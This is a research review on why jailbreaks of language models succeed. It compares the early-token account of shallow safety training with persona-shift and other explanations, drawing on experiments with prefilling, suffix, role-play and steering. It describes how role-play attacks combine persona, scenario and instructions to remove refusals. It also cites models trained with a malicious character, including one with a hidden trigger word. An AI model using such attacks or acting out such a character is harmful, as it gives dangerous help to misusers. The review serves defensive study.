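# Jailbreaks That the Early-Token Explanation of Safety Failure Does Not Cover Well

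## The early-token explanation and what it predicts

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. According to one influential explanation of what jailbreaks have in common, safety training mainly changes the first few words of a model's answer, and anything that gets the model past those words also gets it past its safety training. This early-token explanation accounts well for several attacks, but five others fit it less obviously. In role-play, the user asks the model to answer as some other character. In many-shot prompting, the user fills the prompt with example exchanges in which an assistant complies. In escalation, the user starts with an innocent topic and approaches the harmful one over several turns. The remaining two change the form of the request, by encoding it or by putting it in a low-resource language, one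 with little text for a model to learn from. None of the five requires the attacker to write the beginning of the answer.

### Tokens, base models and refusals

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the answer so far. The software draws a token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The model cannot remove a token, so the opening of an answer becomes part of the input for everything after it.

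Developers build a chat model in two stages. They first pretrain it on a very large body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives and does not consistently refuse harmful requests. They then train it on example answers written by people and on rewards for its own answers, which produces an aligned model that follows instructions but refuses harmful ones. Its refusals tend to begin with stock phrases, called refusal prefixes. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports how often these phrases appeared on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Google's Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

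### Safety a few tokens deep

Other researchers had already noticed that fine-tuning changes the start of a model's answers more than the rest. Qi and colleagues turned this observation into a general account of why safety training fails. They call safety alignment shallow if it changes the base model's output distribution mainly over the first few output tokens, which is enough to induce a basic refusal.

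Their first experiment used base models, which have no safety training. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the HEx-PHI instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge. The researchers then forced its answers to begin with a refusal prefix and let the model continue. The harmful share fell to 16.4% with "I cannot" and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot." With the longer prefix, the base version of Gemma-7B fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, someone who has begun to decline usually goes on declining, and a model learns that pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut, raising the probability of a few openings and leaving the rest of the model's behavior as it was.

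That a shortcut exists does not prove that training took it. For that, Qi and colleagues compared aligned and base models token by token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. At position $k$ of an answer it is

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

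where $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer up to that position, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero where the two models agree exactly. To get a feel for the scale, imagine a vocabulary of two tokens, one that refuses and one that complies. If the aligned model gives them 0.99 and 0.01 where the base model gives 0.10 and 0.90, the divergence is about 2.2. If the aligned model gives 0.60 and 0.40 where the base model gives 0.55 and 0.45, it is about 0.005.

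The harmful answers used for the measurement came from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one for each HEx-PHI instruction. For both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the divergence between the aligned and base models was much higher over the first few tokens than later. So once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example answers do not write refusals that start halfway through harmful instructions, because such a text would be odd. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model itself produces. A model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes it for what would follow.

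The measurement compares the aligned and base models at different positions in the answer, but only for plain harmful instructions. It doesn't measure how they differ on requests in a form that safety training never covered. On those requests, the aligned model might differ little from the base model even at the first token, and "shallow" would then be the wrong word for the problem.

### Four attacks and a remedy

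Qi and colleagues apply the explanation to four kinds of attack. The most direct is a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first tokens of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, and in 2024 Anthropic's interface for Claude also allowed it. An adversarial suffix attack adds a string to the request that has been optimized to make an affirmative opening likely. A decoding attack samples many answers under different randomness settings until one does not refuse. A fine-tuning attack retrains the model on harmful examples. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 such examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps and changed its output distribution most at the first tokens.

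If shallowness is the trouble, deeper training should help, and the researchers tested that as well. Their recovery training teaches a model to return to a refusal after its answer has already begun harmfully. They assembled 256 triplets of a harmful instruction $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce $r$ after the first $k$ tokens of $h$. In half the cases $k$ was zero, which is ordinary refusal training; otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. A second term kept the model's answers $y'$ to harmless instructions $x'$ where they were:

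$$\min_\theta \; \alpha \, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\right], \quad \alpha = 0.2$$

The effect on attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, was large:

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
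| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Decoding, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Decoding, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model lost little general usefulness. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Retraining weakened the suffix attack the least, though the researchers re-optimized that attack against the retrained model.

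In a revised version of the paper, published under the same title at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) report how far the protection extends. When they trained with at most five harmful tokens, a five-token prefill succeeded only 3.0% of the time, but a 40-token prefill succeeded 41.8% of the time. When they trained with up to 100 tokens, a 160-token prefill succeeded 6.7% of the time. Recovery training therefore gives some protection against prefills longer than the harmful text used in training, but less when that text was short.

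Under the suffix attack, the refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 34% to 81%. About 70% of that improvement came from answers that began to comply and then switched to refusing. The other 30% came from requests that the model now refused outright. These outright refusals are not recoveries, and they are unsurprising because half of the training examples were plain refusals.

The best causal evidence that the opening tokens matter comes from fine-tuning attacks. Qi and colleagues changed the training objective to penalize drift from the aligned model strongly over the first five tokens and weakly afterwards. Fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples then gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. A weak penalty at every position barely lowered the rate, to 86.2%. A strong penalty at every position also kept the model safe but badly impaired its ability to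 learn arithmetic word problems.

### What the paper leaves open

The paper's main experiments include none of the five families. The closest they come to role-play is a fine-tuning attack that trains the model to describe itself as an absolutely obedient agent, but this attack changes the model's weights, while role-play changes only the prompt. The 2024 text claims to help explain "multiple recently discovered vulnerabilities". The ICLR version narrows this claim, saying that the notion explains various vulnerabilities, "though not universally for all vulnerabilities".

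That version also has an appendix on three attacks whose inputs look unlike ordinary safety-training data. One asks the model to converse in a cipher of its own. It never succeeded on Llama-2-7B-Chat, before or after recovery training, so the result is uninformative. A collection of jailbreak prompts from the internet succeeded only 4.0% of the time before the training, which left little room for improvement, and never succeeded after it. The third attack, the only informative one, hides the request in a programming task. Recovery training lowered its success rate from 82.5% to 53.5%. Qi and colleagues add that they did not intend their training to address every jailbreak. Prateek Mittal, one of the Princeton researchers, said in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deep alignment is necessary but not sufficient for more robust defenses.

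### Two factors

A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that an answer which opens with a refusal never turns harmful. The probability of a harmful answer to the request $x$ is then a product:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = P(\text{non-refusing opening} \mid x) \times P(\text{harm} \mid x, \text{non-refusing opening})$$

Invented numbers can illustrate shallow alignment. Suppose a plain harmful request gets a non-refusing opening with probability 0.01, and such an opening leads to harm with probability 0.9. The probability of harm is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, so the model looks safe. A prefilling attack raises the first probability to 1, which raises the probability of harm to 0.9. The attack does not change the model; the second probability was already 0.9, but ordinary testing did not expose it.

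If a request came in a form that safety training didn't cover, the model would have no particular tendency to refuse it, so it would open without a refusal eight times in ten. The probability of harm would then be 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, which is almost as high as under prefilling, even though nobody forced any tokens of the answer.

Recovery training works on the second factor. If it lowers that factor from 0.9 to 0.05 for plain requests, prefilling succeeds on them 5% of the time. For the unfamiliar request, the probability falls to 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.04, if the model has learned to turn back from harmful answers in general, but stays at 0.72 if it has learned to do so only after requests like those in the training set. The arithmetic does not determine which of these happens, because both factors depend on $x$.

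The example also separates two claims. The weak claim, that the response to a successful jailbreak does not open with a refusal, is nearly true by definition. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes an exception, a jailbreak that asks for a lecture on content policy first and the forbidden answer afterwards. The strong claim is that the loss of the opening refusal causes the failure and that deeper training would fix it. Prefilling strongly supports this claim, because displacing the opening is the entire attack. For the unfamiliar request, the strong claim gets the order wrong, because the opening refusal was missing as a result of something that had already failed. The early-token explanation does not account for that earlier failure.

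Forcing a refusal prefix onto a jailbroken model's answer cannot decide between the two claims, even if the harm disappears, because the prefix works whatever caused the harm. The same prefix makes a base model nearly harmless, though nobody would attribute a base model's harmful answers to a displaced refusal.

### Rival explanations

Two of the main alternatives are older than the early-token explanation. Wei and colleagues proposed both in 2023 after studying jailbreaks of GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The first is competing objectives, in which training to continue text plausibly and to follow instructions outweighs training to refuse. An attacker exploits this by writing a prompt to which a refusal would be a poor continuation or would break harmless-looking instructions. The second is mismatched generalization, in which the model's abilities extend to a kind of input that its safety training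 did not reach. Pretraining covers far more kinds of input than safety training does, so a model can often understand a request, such as an encoded one, that it never learned to refuse.

Wei and colleagues argue that scale will not remove competing objectives, since the conflict is in what developers train for. Scale may make mismatched generalization worse, because a more capable model can interpret more kinds of input and its safety training has to cover all of them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) still uses this scheme, applying it to an open OpenAI model on a small set of 70 prompts.

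The competing-objectives and early-token explanations overlap. The two leading examples of competing objectives in *Jailbroken* are a prompt that asks the model to begin with a cheerful, compliant phrase and a prompt that forbids the usual words of refusal, and both act on the opening of the response. When Wei and colleagues replaced the compliant phrase with a neutral greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers that the phrase had drawn out. The competing-objectives explanation also gives a reason why the model accepts that opening. Mismatched generalization does not overlap with the early-token explanation in this way, because the attacker need not manipulate the opening or ask for anything about it.

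A newer alternative is persona shift. A persona is the character whose answers the model is producing, by default a helpful assistant. Under the persona selection model (Marks and colleagues, 2026), a model learns to produce the speech of many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them. If so, refusing is a habit of the assistant, and a context that brings out a different character brings out different habits. The change of persona would come first and cause the loss of refusal, which is also the order described in the title of *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026). Researchers can test this with the Assistant Axis, a measure of how far a model is from its default persona.

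These explanations can all be true at once. An elaborate role-play prompt may be unlike anything in safety training, give instructions that conflict with refusal, and change the model's persona. Whichever of these leads the model to comply, its answer will begin without "I cannot", so telling the explanations apart requires looking at what happens inside the model before the answer begins.

### Two directions inside the model

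A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates in turn. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the activations lie further along this direction when the concept is more strongly present. To test whether the direction causes a behavior, they can steer the model by adding the direction to the activations or removing it.

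Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction for refusal. They ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the formatting tokens that stand between the user's instruction and the model's answer. The difference between the two averages is a candidate direction,

$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

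They computed one candidate direction for each layer and token position and kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate examples. Adding $\mathbf{r}$ to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga and warned that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction everywhere, by subtracting each activation's component along it, made models comply with harmful requests. This held in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

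Calling the refusal direction "single" was a little too strong. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports a replication in which removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in several categories unrelated to safety, such as incomplete or unanswerable ones, after a direction derived from safety refusals was removed. Different kinds of refusal have a large component in common but are not identical, and the direction remains a good tool for harmful requests.

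Arditi and colleagues read the refusal direction from tokens of the prompt, before the model starts its answer, so the refusal prefix is the first visible sign of a state that already exists.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that that state does not amount to recognizing harm, and that a separate harmfulness direction tracks whether the model registers a request as harmful. Because a model may stop refusing a request when the formatting tokens after the instruction are deleted, they compared its hidden states at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model wrongly accepted lay close to harmful requests that it refused. At the end of the prompt, the same requests lay close to harmless ones that it accepted. The first position therefore reflects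 harmfulness, while the second reflects refusal. They report that the two directions are nearly perpendicular in Llama-2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can produce refusals, so the researchers needed a task on which the two would have different effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". When the researchers measured both signals on jailbreak prompts, they found that some weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact.

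A reader of Zhao and colleagues' own summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" to a question is not declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues conceded that their refusal direction may be shallow in this sense, tied more to the words of refusal than to a decision to decline. For the harmfulness direction, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the last token of the instruction accounted for the readings in 71 of 75 training runs. In the data used to find the direction, 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word but only 19% of the harmless ones did, so a direction that seemed to track harm could have been tracking punctuation. A reading along the harmfulness direction is therefore weak evidence by itself. It is stronger evidence when the harmful and harmless examples match in form, or when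 steering changes the model's judgment, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' task.

### Four tests

With these instruments one can put the same four questions to each kind of attack.

1. Does the model register the harm? If the harmfulness signal is missing for an encoded or translated request and present for the plain version, recognition has failed to generalize. If the signal is there, the fault lies somewhere between recognition and refusal. That still leaves room for mismatched generalization, since a model may recognize harm in a form in which it never learned to act on it. It also leaves room for competing objectives and for a change of persona.

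2. Has the model's state changed before the first response token? Prefilling gives a clean baseline. These models process text from left to right, so their activations over the prompt cannot depend on anything that comes later, and at the end of the prompt a model under a prefilling attack is in exactly the state from which it would have refused. A jailbreak that rewrites the prompt is bound to change the activations somehow. What counts is whether they move along the refusal direction, the harmfulness direction or the Assistant Axis. *HARC* (2026) reports movement along the first two for several attacks. Even the suffix attack, which Qi and colleagues claim for the early-token explanation, is a mixed case: its target is the opening, but Arditi and colleagues found that suffixes suppress the refusal direction while the model is still processing the prompt.

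3. Does restoring that state restore refusal? Two signals can fall together without one causing the other, and steering is the way to find out. This test needs a control. Enough of the refusal direction makes a model refuse to discuss yoga, so a refusal that returns under steering is informative only if the model still answers harmless requests in the same format.

4. Does recovery training help? The strong claim predicts a drop like the one for a 40-token prefill, from 57.0% to 4.5%. The code attack's drop from 82.5% to 53.5% is what a partial fit looks like. Even a large drop needs a closer look, because the model may have learned to turn back after a bad start or may simply refuse more requests at the outset, and only turning back is what the early-token explanation predicts. If there is no drop, either the model never learned to turn back on that kind of input, or something in the context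 keeps overriding what it learned.

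## Role-play and persona attacks

In a role-play attack, the attacker states the harmful request openly in ordinary English and surrounds it with a persona, a scenario, and task instructions. The persona establishes who is supposed to be answering, the scenario gives a reason for the question, and the instructions set the form of the answer.

Chatbot users first wrote these prompts by hand. Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) automated the work in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*. They had GPT-4 propose characters who would plausibly go along with a given kind of misuse and then write prompts that put a target model into those roles. Across 43 categories of misuse, the share of answers that a classifier judged harmful rose from 0.23% to 42.48% for GPT-4, from 1.40% to 61.03% for Anthropic's Claude 2, and from 0.23% to 35.92%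 for Vicuna-33B, an open model. The true rates were probably higher, because the classifier missed about a third of the harmful answers in a sample the researchers labeled by hand.

Those models are long out of date, but the distinction in the data between questions a model would normally answer and requests it would normally refuse still matters. The attack worked best on xenophobia (96.3% of answers, averaged over the three models), disinformation campaigns (83.0%) and sexism (80.7%), and some of the test questions are innocent without a persona. One asks what roles men and women have in society. GPT-4, in character, answered that women belong at home. Without the persona it would presumably have given a bland reply, so the harm came from the character and not from removing a refusal, and an explanation based on refusal prefixes does not apply. Models normally refuse requests for drug synthesis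 or bomb-making outright, so the early-token and persona explanations are real alternatives for those requests.

### The Assistant Axis

Testing the persona explanation requires a measure of which character a model is producing. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built one in *The Assistant Axis* for three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They started with a list of 275 roles, ranging from consultant and reviewer to ghost and hive. For each role they wrote five system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation) and asked the model the same 240 questions under each, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A second model judged whether each answer was fully, partly or not in character. They discarded the answers that were not in character and averaged the model's middle-layer activations over all the tokens of the rest to get the role vector. They also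 asked the 240 questions with no role, or with an instruction to answer normally, and averaged those activations to get a vector for the default assistant.

The Assistant Axis is the difference between the default assistant and the average role,

$$\mathbf{v} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} \boldsymbol{\mu}_{i}$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th role that the model played fully. To place a model on the axis, one projects its current activations onto $\mathbf{v}$. A high value means that the model is close to its default persona.

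Subtracting any two averages gives a direction, so Lu and colleagues needed to show that this one is important in the model. They ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the leading component had bards, ghosts and tricksters toward one end and evaluators, analysts and consultants toward the other. The default assistant was almost at one extreme. This component pointed in much the same direction as the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. So characters differ inside these models mainly in how much they resemble the assistant.

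Lu and colleagues obtained causal evidence by steering models along the axis. When they told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. After they steered it away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering pushed Llama and Gemma into mystical, theatrical prose. They also steered two base models toward the assistant end, and these began to describe themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. The axis therefore seems to come largely from pretraining, with later training adding associations such as being an AI. It was measured in English, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that the corresponding direction in low-resource languages is weaker and less similar to the English one.

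### What steering does to a persona jailbreak

Lu and colleagues tested jailbreaks using 1,100 pairs of a persona prompt and a harmful question from Shah and colleagues' data. The attacks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Without a persona, the same questions led to harmful answers only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Steering toward the assistant substantially reduced harmful answers, and steering away from it slightly increased them.

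After steering, the models usually still answered the question, but harmlessly. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. When Llama was cast as a violent eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, it suggested vandalism and cyberattacks before steering, and boycotts and complaints to regulators afterward. A theory centered on refusal prefixes would not predict this, because the model became safe again without saying "I cannot". The result partly reflects the test data, since questions like this one can be answered harmlessly, unlike a request for a working explosive.

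A model's distance from the assistant persona also roughly predicts whether it will answer harmfully. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model a role and an unrelated question in the first turn, then asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first answer was from the assistant persona, the more often the second answer was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. A model close to the assistant persona almost never answered harmfully. Further away, the character it played mattered a good deal. A demon gave more harmful answers than an angel, although both were about equally far from the assistant persona.

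Lu and colleagues then turned steering into a defense, which they call activation capping. Constant steering pushes the model even when nothing is wrong. Capping intervenes only when the projection onto the axis falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{v}\,\min\left(\langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{v} \rangle - \tau,\; 0\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation at one layer and $\mathbf{v}$ is the axis, scaled to length one. Suppose $\tau$ is 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is zero and the activation doesn't change. If the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds $2\mathbf{v}$ and raises the projection to 5. Although the method is called a cap, it keeps the projection from falling below $\tau$. The researchers set $\tau$ near the assistant's typical value and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

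Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on four tests of general ability. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold by their results on these same tests, so the figure may overstate the method's effect somewhat. Even if the figure is accurate, about two in five of the harmful answers remained, although the models were held at the assistant's usual position on the axis. Either the axis captures only part of what a persona is, or persona prompts also elicit harmful answers by some means other than changing the persona.

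One conversation from the paper shows the persona changing over time. The user first casts Qwen as an information broker who deals in insider trading, and the projection starts far from the assistant. It falls further when the user asks about the broker's background, because Qwen must invent a life story. It rises when the user asks for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough of these, the projection is back in the assistant's range. When the user next asks for help obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refuses in half of the runs, though it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions. With capping, Qwen still plays the broker but refuses unethical requests or steers them toward legal alternatives.

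The original jailbreak and Qwen's compliant replies to it were still in the context when Qwen refused. Each turn starts a new answer, so Qwen can always begin with a refusal, but the early-token explanation gives no reason why this should become more likely after some harmless questions about research. The persona explanation does, since a few practical questions could pull the model back to its default persona. This fits the finding that, across many simulated conversations, the latest user message alone predicted fairly well where the next reply would fall on the axis.

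This is a single scripted conversation with one open model, and Lu and colleagues note that they tested no frontier or reasoning models. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from 10 organizations in long coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially from the assistant persona. Lu and colleagues had found that coding was among the topics that kept a model close to that persona, though their conversations ran to only 15 turns. The drift in *ContextEcho* mostly affected the models' tone and how they described themselves, so it shows that the default persona can drift in current systems, but not that this drift leads to harmful help.

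Lu and colleagues' evidence also does not show whether role-play changes the model before it answers, because they measure the axis on the tokens of the answer. A model that is already writing as a criminal will have un-assistant-like activations whatever made it start. Finding out would require measuring activations on the tokens of the prompt.

### Where the harm signal weakens

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote four role-play prompts, each set in a professional context such as threat analysis or historical research, and inserted requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. They tested four models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Without role-play, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the requests, depending on the model and the collection. With role-play, they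 refused between 0% and 10.4%. Letting the one reasoning model, Qwen3-14B, reason before answering made almost no difference. It refused 0.5% of the AdvBench requests and 0.1% of the HarmBench requests.

The comparison is flawed for three of the models because the plain requests came with a system message telling the model that it is a helpful assistant, and the role-play prompts did not. Removing this reminder of the assistant persona could itself weaken refusal. Gemma does not accept system messages, so its comparison does not have this flaw, and its refusal rate still fell from 52.7% to 4.2% on AdvBench.

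To see what happened inside the models, the researchers wrote a benign counterpart for every harmful request, on the same topic and in the same form. The difference between a model's average activations on the two sets is a signal that separates harmful from benign. They measured this difference for plain requests, $\mathbf{d}_{\text{plain}}$, and again inside the role-play prompt, $\mathbf{d}_{\text{role}}$, and asked how much of the first survived in the second:

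$$\rho = \frac{\langle \mathbf{d}_{\text{role}}, \mathbf{d}_{\text{plain}} \rangle}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_{\text{plain}} \rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 means the signal kept its full strength along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains there. They measured this at the tokens of the request and at the formatting tokens that introduce the answer. Zhao and colleagues had read harmfulness and refusal from similar positions.

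On AdvBench requests where role-play had removed the refusal, the signal in the later layers was at 0.75 to 0.80 of its reference strength at the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the formatting tokens just before the answer. On HarmBench, the corresponding ranges were 0.79 to 0.85 and 0.17 to 0.25. This suggests that the model detects the harm but the signal weakens before the answer starts, which Chowdhury and colleagues call safety-relay attenuation. They found a similar pattern with role-play prompts that other models had written.

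The contrast is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the model processes text from left to right, so instructions placed after the request cannot alter the request's activations, which explains part of the signal's survival there. Second, the signal also dropped when the model went on to refuse. In those cases it was 0.26 to 0.30 just before the answer on AdvBench, roughly double the level for lost refusals but still far below 1. Most of the drop therefore accompanies the role-play format itself, and the loss of refusal goes with a further drop.

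The researchers next restored the missing signal by adding the difference between the plain and role-play signals at the formatting tokens in a single layer, leaving the prompt unchanged. In selected settings, refusal returned in up to 100% of cases, and in Llama-3.1-8B it returned every time under all four prompts. The correction was less reliable in other models. In Qwen3-14B, it raised the refusal rate by 99.2 percentage points for one AdvBench prompt but by only 0.2 for another. These results are best cases because the researchers computed and tested each correction on the same requests.

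In a related experiment on held-out requests, Chowdhury and colleagues shifted the model's state toward what it would have been without the scenario. Refusals of harmful requests increased, but refusals of benign requests also rose, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The state just before the answer clearly controls whether the model refuses. The experiment doesn't show that role-play works by erasing the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests, because the shift increased refusals largely regardless of whether a request was harmful.

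A finer intervention came closer. In Llama, the researchers took three attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens, and replaced their outputs with those produced for the same request without the scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 points, while replacing the outputs of random groups of heads did not have this effect. The researchers suspected that the three heads distinguish acting out a scenario from analyzing it. However, the effect also changed when they gave the instruction to analyze in different words with the same meaning, so it is still unclear what the heads respond to.

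### How much the persona contributes

Because Chowdhury and colleagues had cut each prompt into a persona, a scenario and task instructions, they could test every combination. These are the averages for three of the models:

| Text around the request | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
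| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All of them | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The persona, the scenario and the instructions each have little effect alone. Telling a model that it is somebody else, for example, raises harmful answers by less than four points. The parts have more effect in combination, and the strongest pair is the scenario and the instructions. Averaged over all four models, adding the scenario to the instructions raises harmful answers by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raises them by 53.7 points. Adding the persona to both raises them by only a further 12.4 points.

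That last number is low partly because the persona is added last, when few refusals are left to remove. In the table, adding the persona to the scenario alone makes a difference of 31.2 points. A fairer measure averages each part's contribution over all six possible orders of adding the parts. By this measure, the persona accounts for about 15 of the 66 points that separate a plain request from the full prompt, the scenario for about 24 and the instructions for about 27. The persona's share is also the least certain. The judging model marked about one response in six as uncertain. If all those labels were wrong in the direction that inflates the measured effects, the persona's 12.4 points could disappear, but the large effects of the scenario and instructions would remain.

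This result is weaker evidence against the persona explanation than it looks, because the study varied a piece of text, while the explanation concerns a state of the model. A scenario and an instruction to write a certain kind of report already imply an author, so a model could adopt that character without a sentence that names it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) offers some support for this reading. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into separate features, to identify features that shift a model between the assistant and a role-play persona. Most of these features were nearly inactive when the model spoke as the assistant, moderately active in role-play and most active in stories. Role-play may therefore use the same mechanisms as storytelling, in which case a scenario alone could move the model away from the assistant.

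The personas in Chowdhury and colleagues' study are all respectable professionals: analysts, officers and researchers. Lu and colleagues found analysts and researchers at the assistant end of persona space, where harmful answers were very rare. If distance from the assistant determined how well a persona worked, these should be among the weakest an attacker could choose, yet with a scenario and instructions they nearly eliminated refusals. Chowdhury and colleagues did not place their prompts on the Assistant Axis, so the full prompt may move a model further from the assistant than the job title would suggest. Until somebody makes that measurement, the evidence for the persona explanation is strongest for villainous characters and much weaker for professional ones.

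### Suppressing the persona

If the persona explanation is right, removing the persona should restore refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested this in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* on Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running summary instead of using attention. A persona attack succeeded on it 81.5% of the time. They suppressed what they called the persona direction, which is the direction that the role-play prompt added to the model's activations on harmful requests. They also tried amplifying the refusal direction, alone and in combination.

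| Intervention on Falcon-Mamba-7B | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 81.5% |
| Suppress the persona direction | 79.5% |
| Amplify the refusal direction | 38.0% |
| Both | 17.5% |

In this model, suppressing the persona alone did almost nothing to restore refusals. The model stopped speaking in character but still gave the harmful answer. Once the refusal direction was strong, however, suppressing the persona cut attack success by a further 20.5 points. As in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, the persona matters mostly in combination with another factor.

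With a stronger version of the intervention, which amplified refusal at several layers, 169 of 200 answers opened with a refusal disclaimer, up from 13 without it. Yet a judge who read the whole answers still found 60 of them (30.0%) harmful. Only 31 answers lacked the disclaimer, so at least 29 began with one and then gave harmful content. Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that the role-play context keeps reviving the character as the answer proceeds and pulls the answer back toward compliance. By contrast, the same intervention on the same model reduced the success rate of an attack that forces a compliant opening from 98.0% to 5.0%.

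It is doubtful how widely this result holds. On Mistral-7B, an ordinary transformer, the combined treatment lowered the attack's success rate only from 86.0% to 51.0%. With a stronger persona prompt, amplifying refusal alone lowered it from 97.0% to 77.0% and the combined treatment lowered it to 5.0%, though in a single run. The combined treatment failed on two other architectures. The name "persona direction" is also misleading, because the direction includes everything that the role-play prompt adds to a request, such as its scenario, instructions and formatting. This makes it a poor test of the character's effect alone.

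### An "evil" character

The clearest sign of a harmful character in a jailbroken model comes from models deliberately trained to have one. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers written in the voice of a malicious assistant, then attacked them with prompts that matched that voice. The attacks succeeded 76% of the time on Llama and 81% on Qwen. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave concrete, usable instructions.

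They also computed an "evil" persona vector, a direction that tracks malicious character in the model's activations. In the fine-tuned Qwen, successful persona jailbreaks produced strong activity along this vector, while harmful requests that the model refused produced activity near the baseline. The same pattern appeared in a version of the model that behaved maliciously only when the prompt contained a trigger word.

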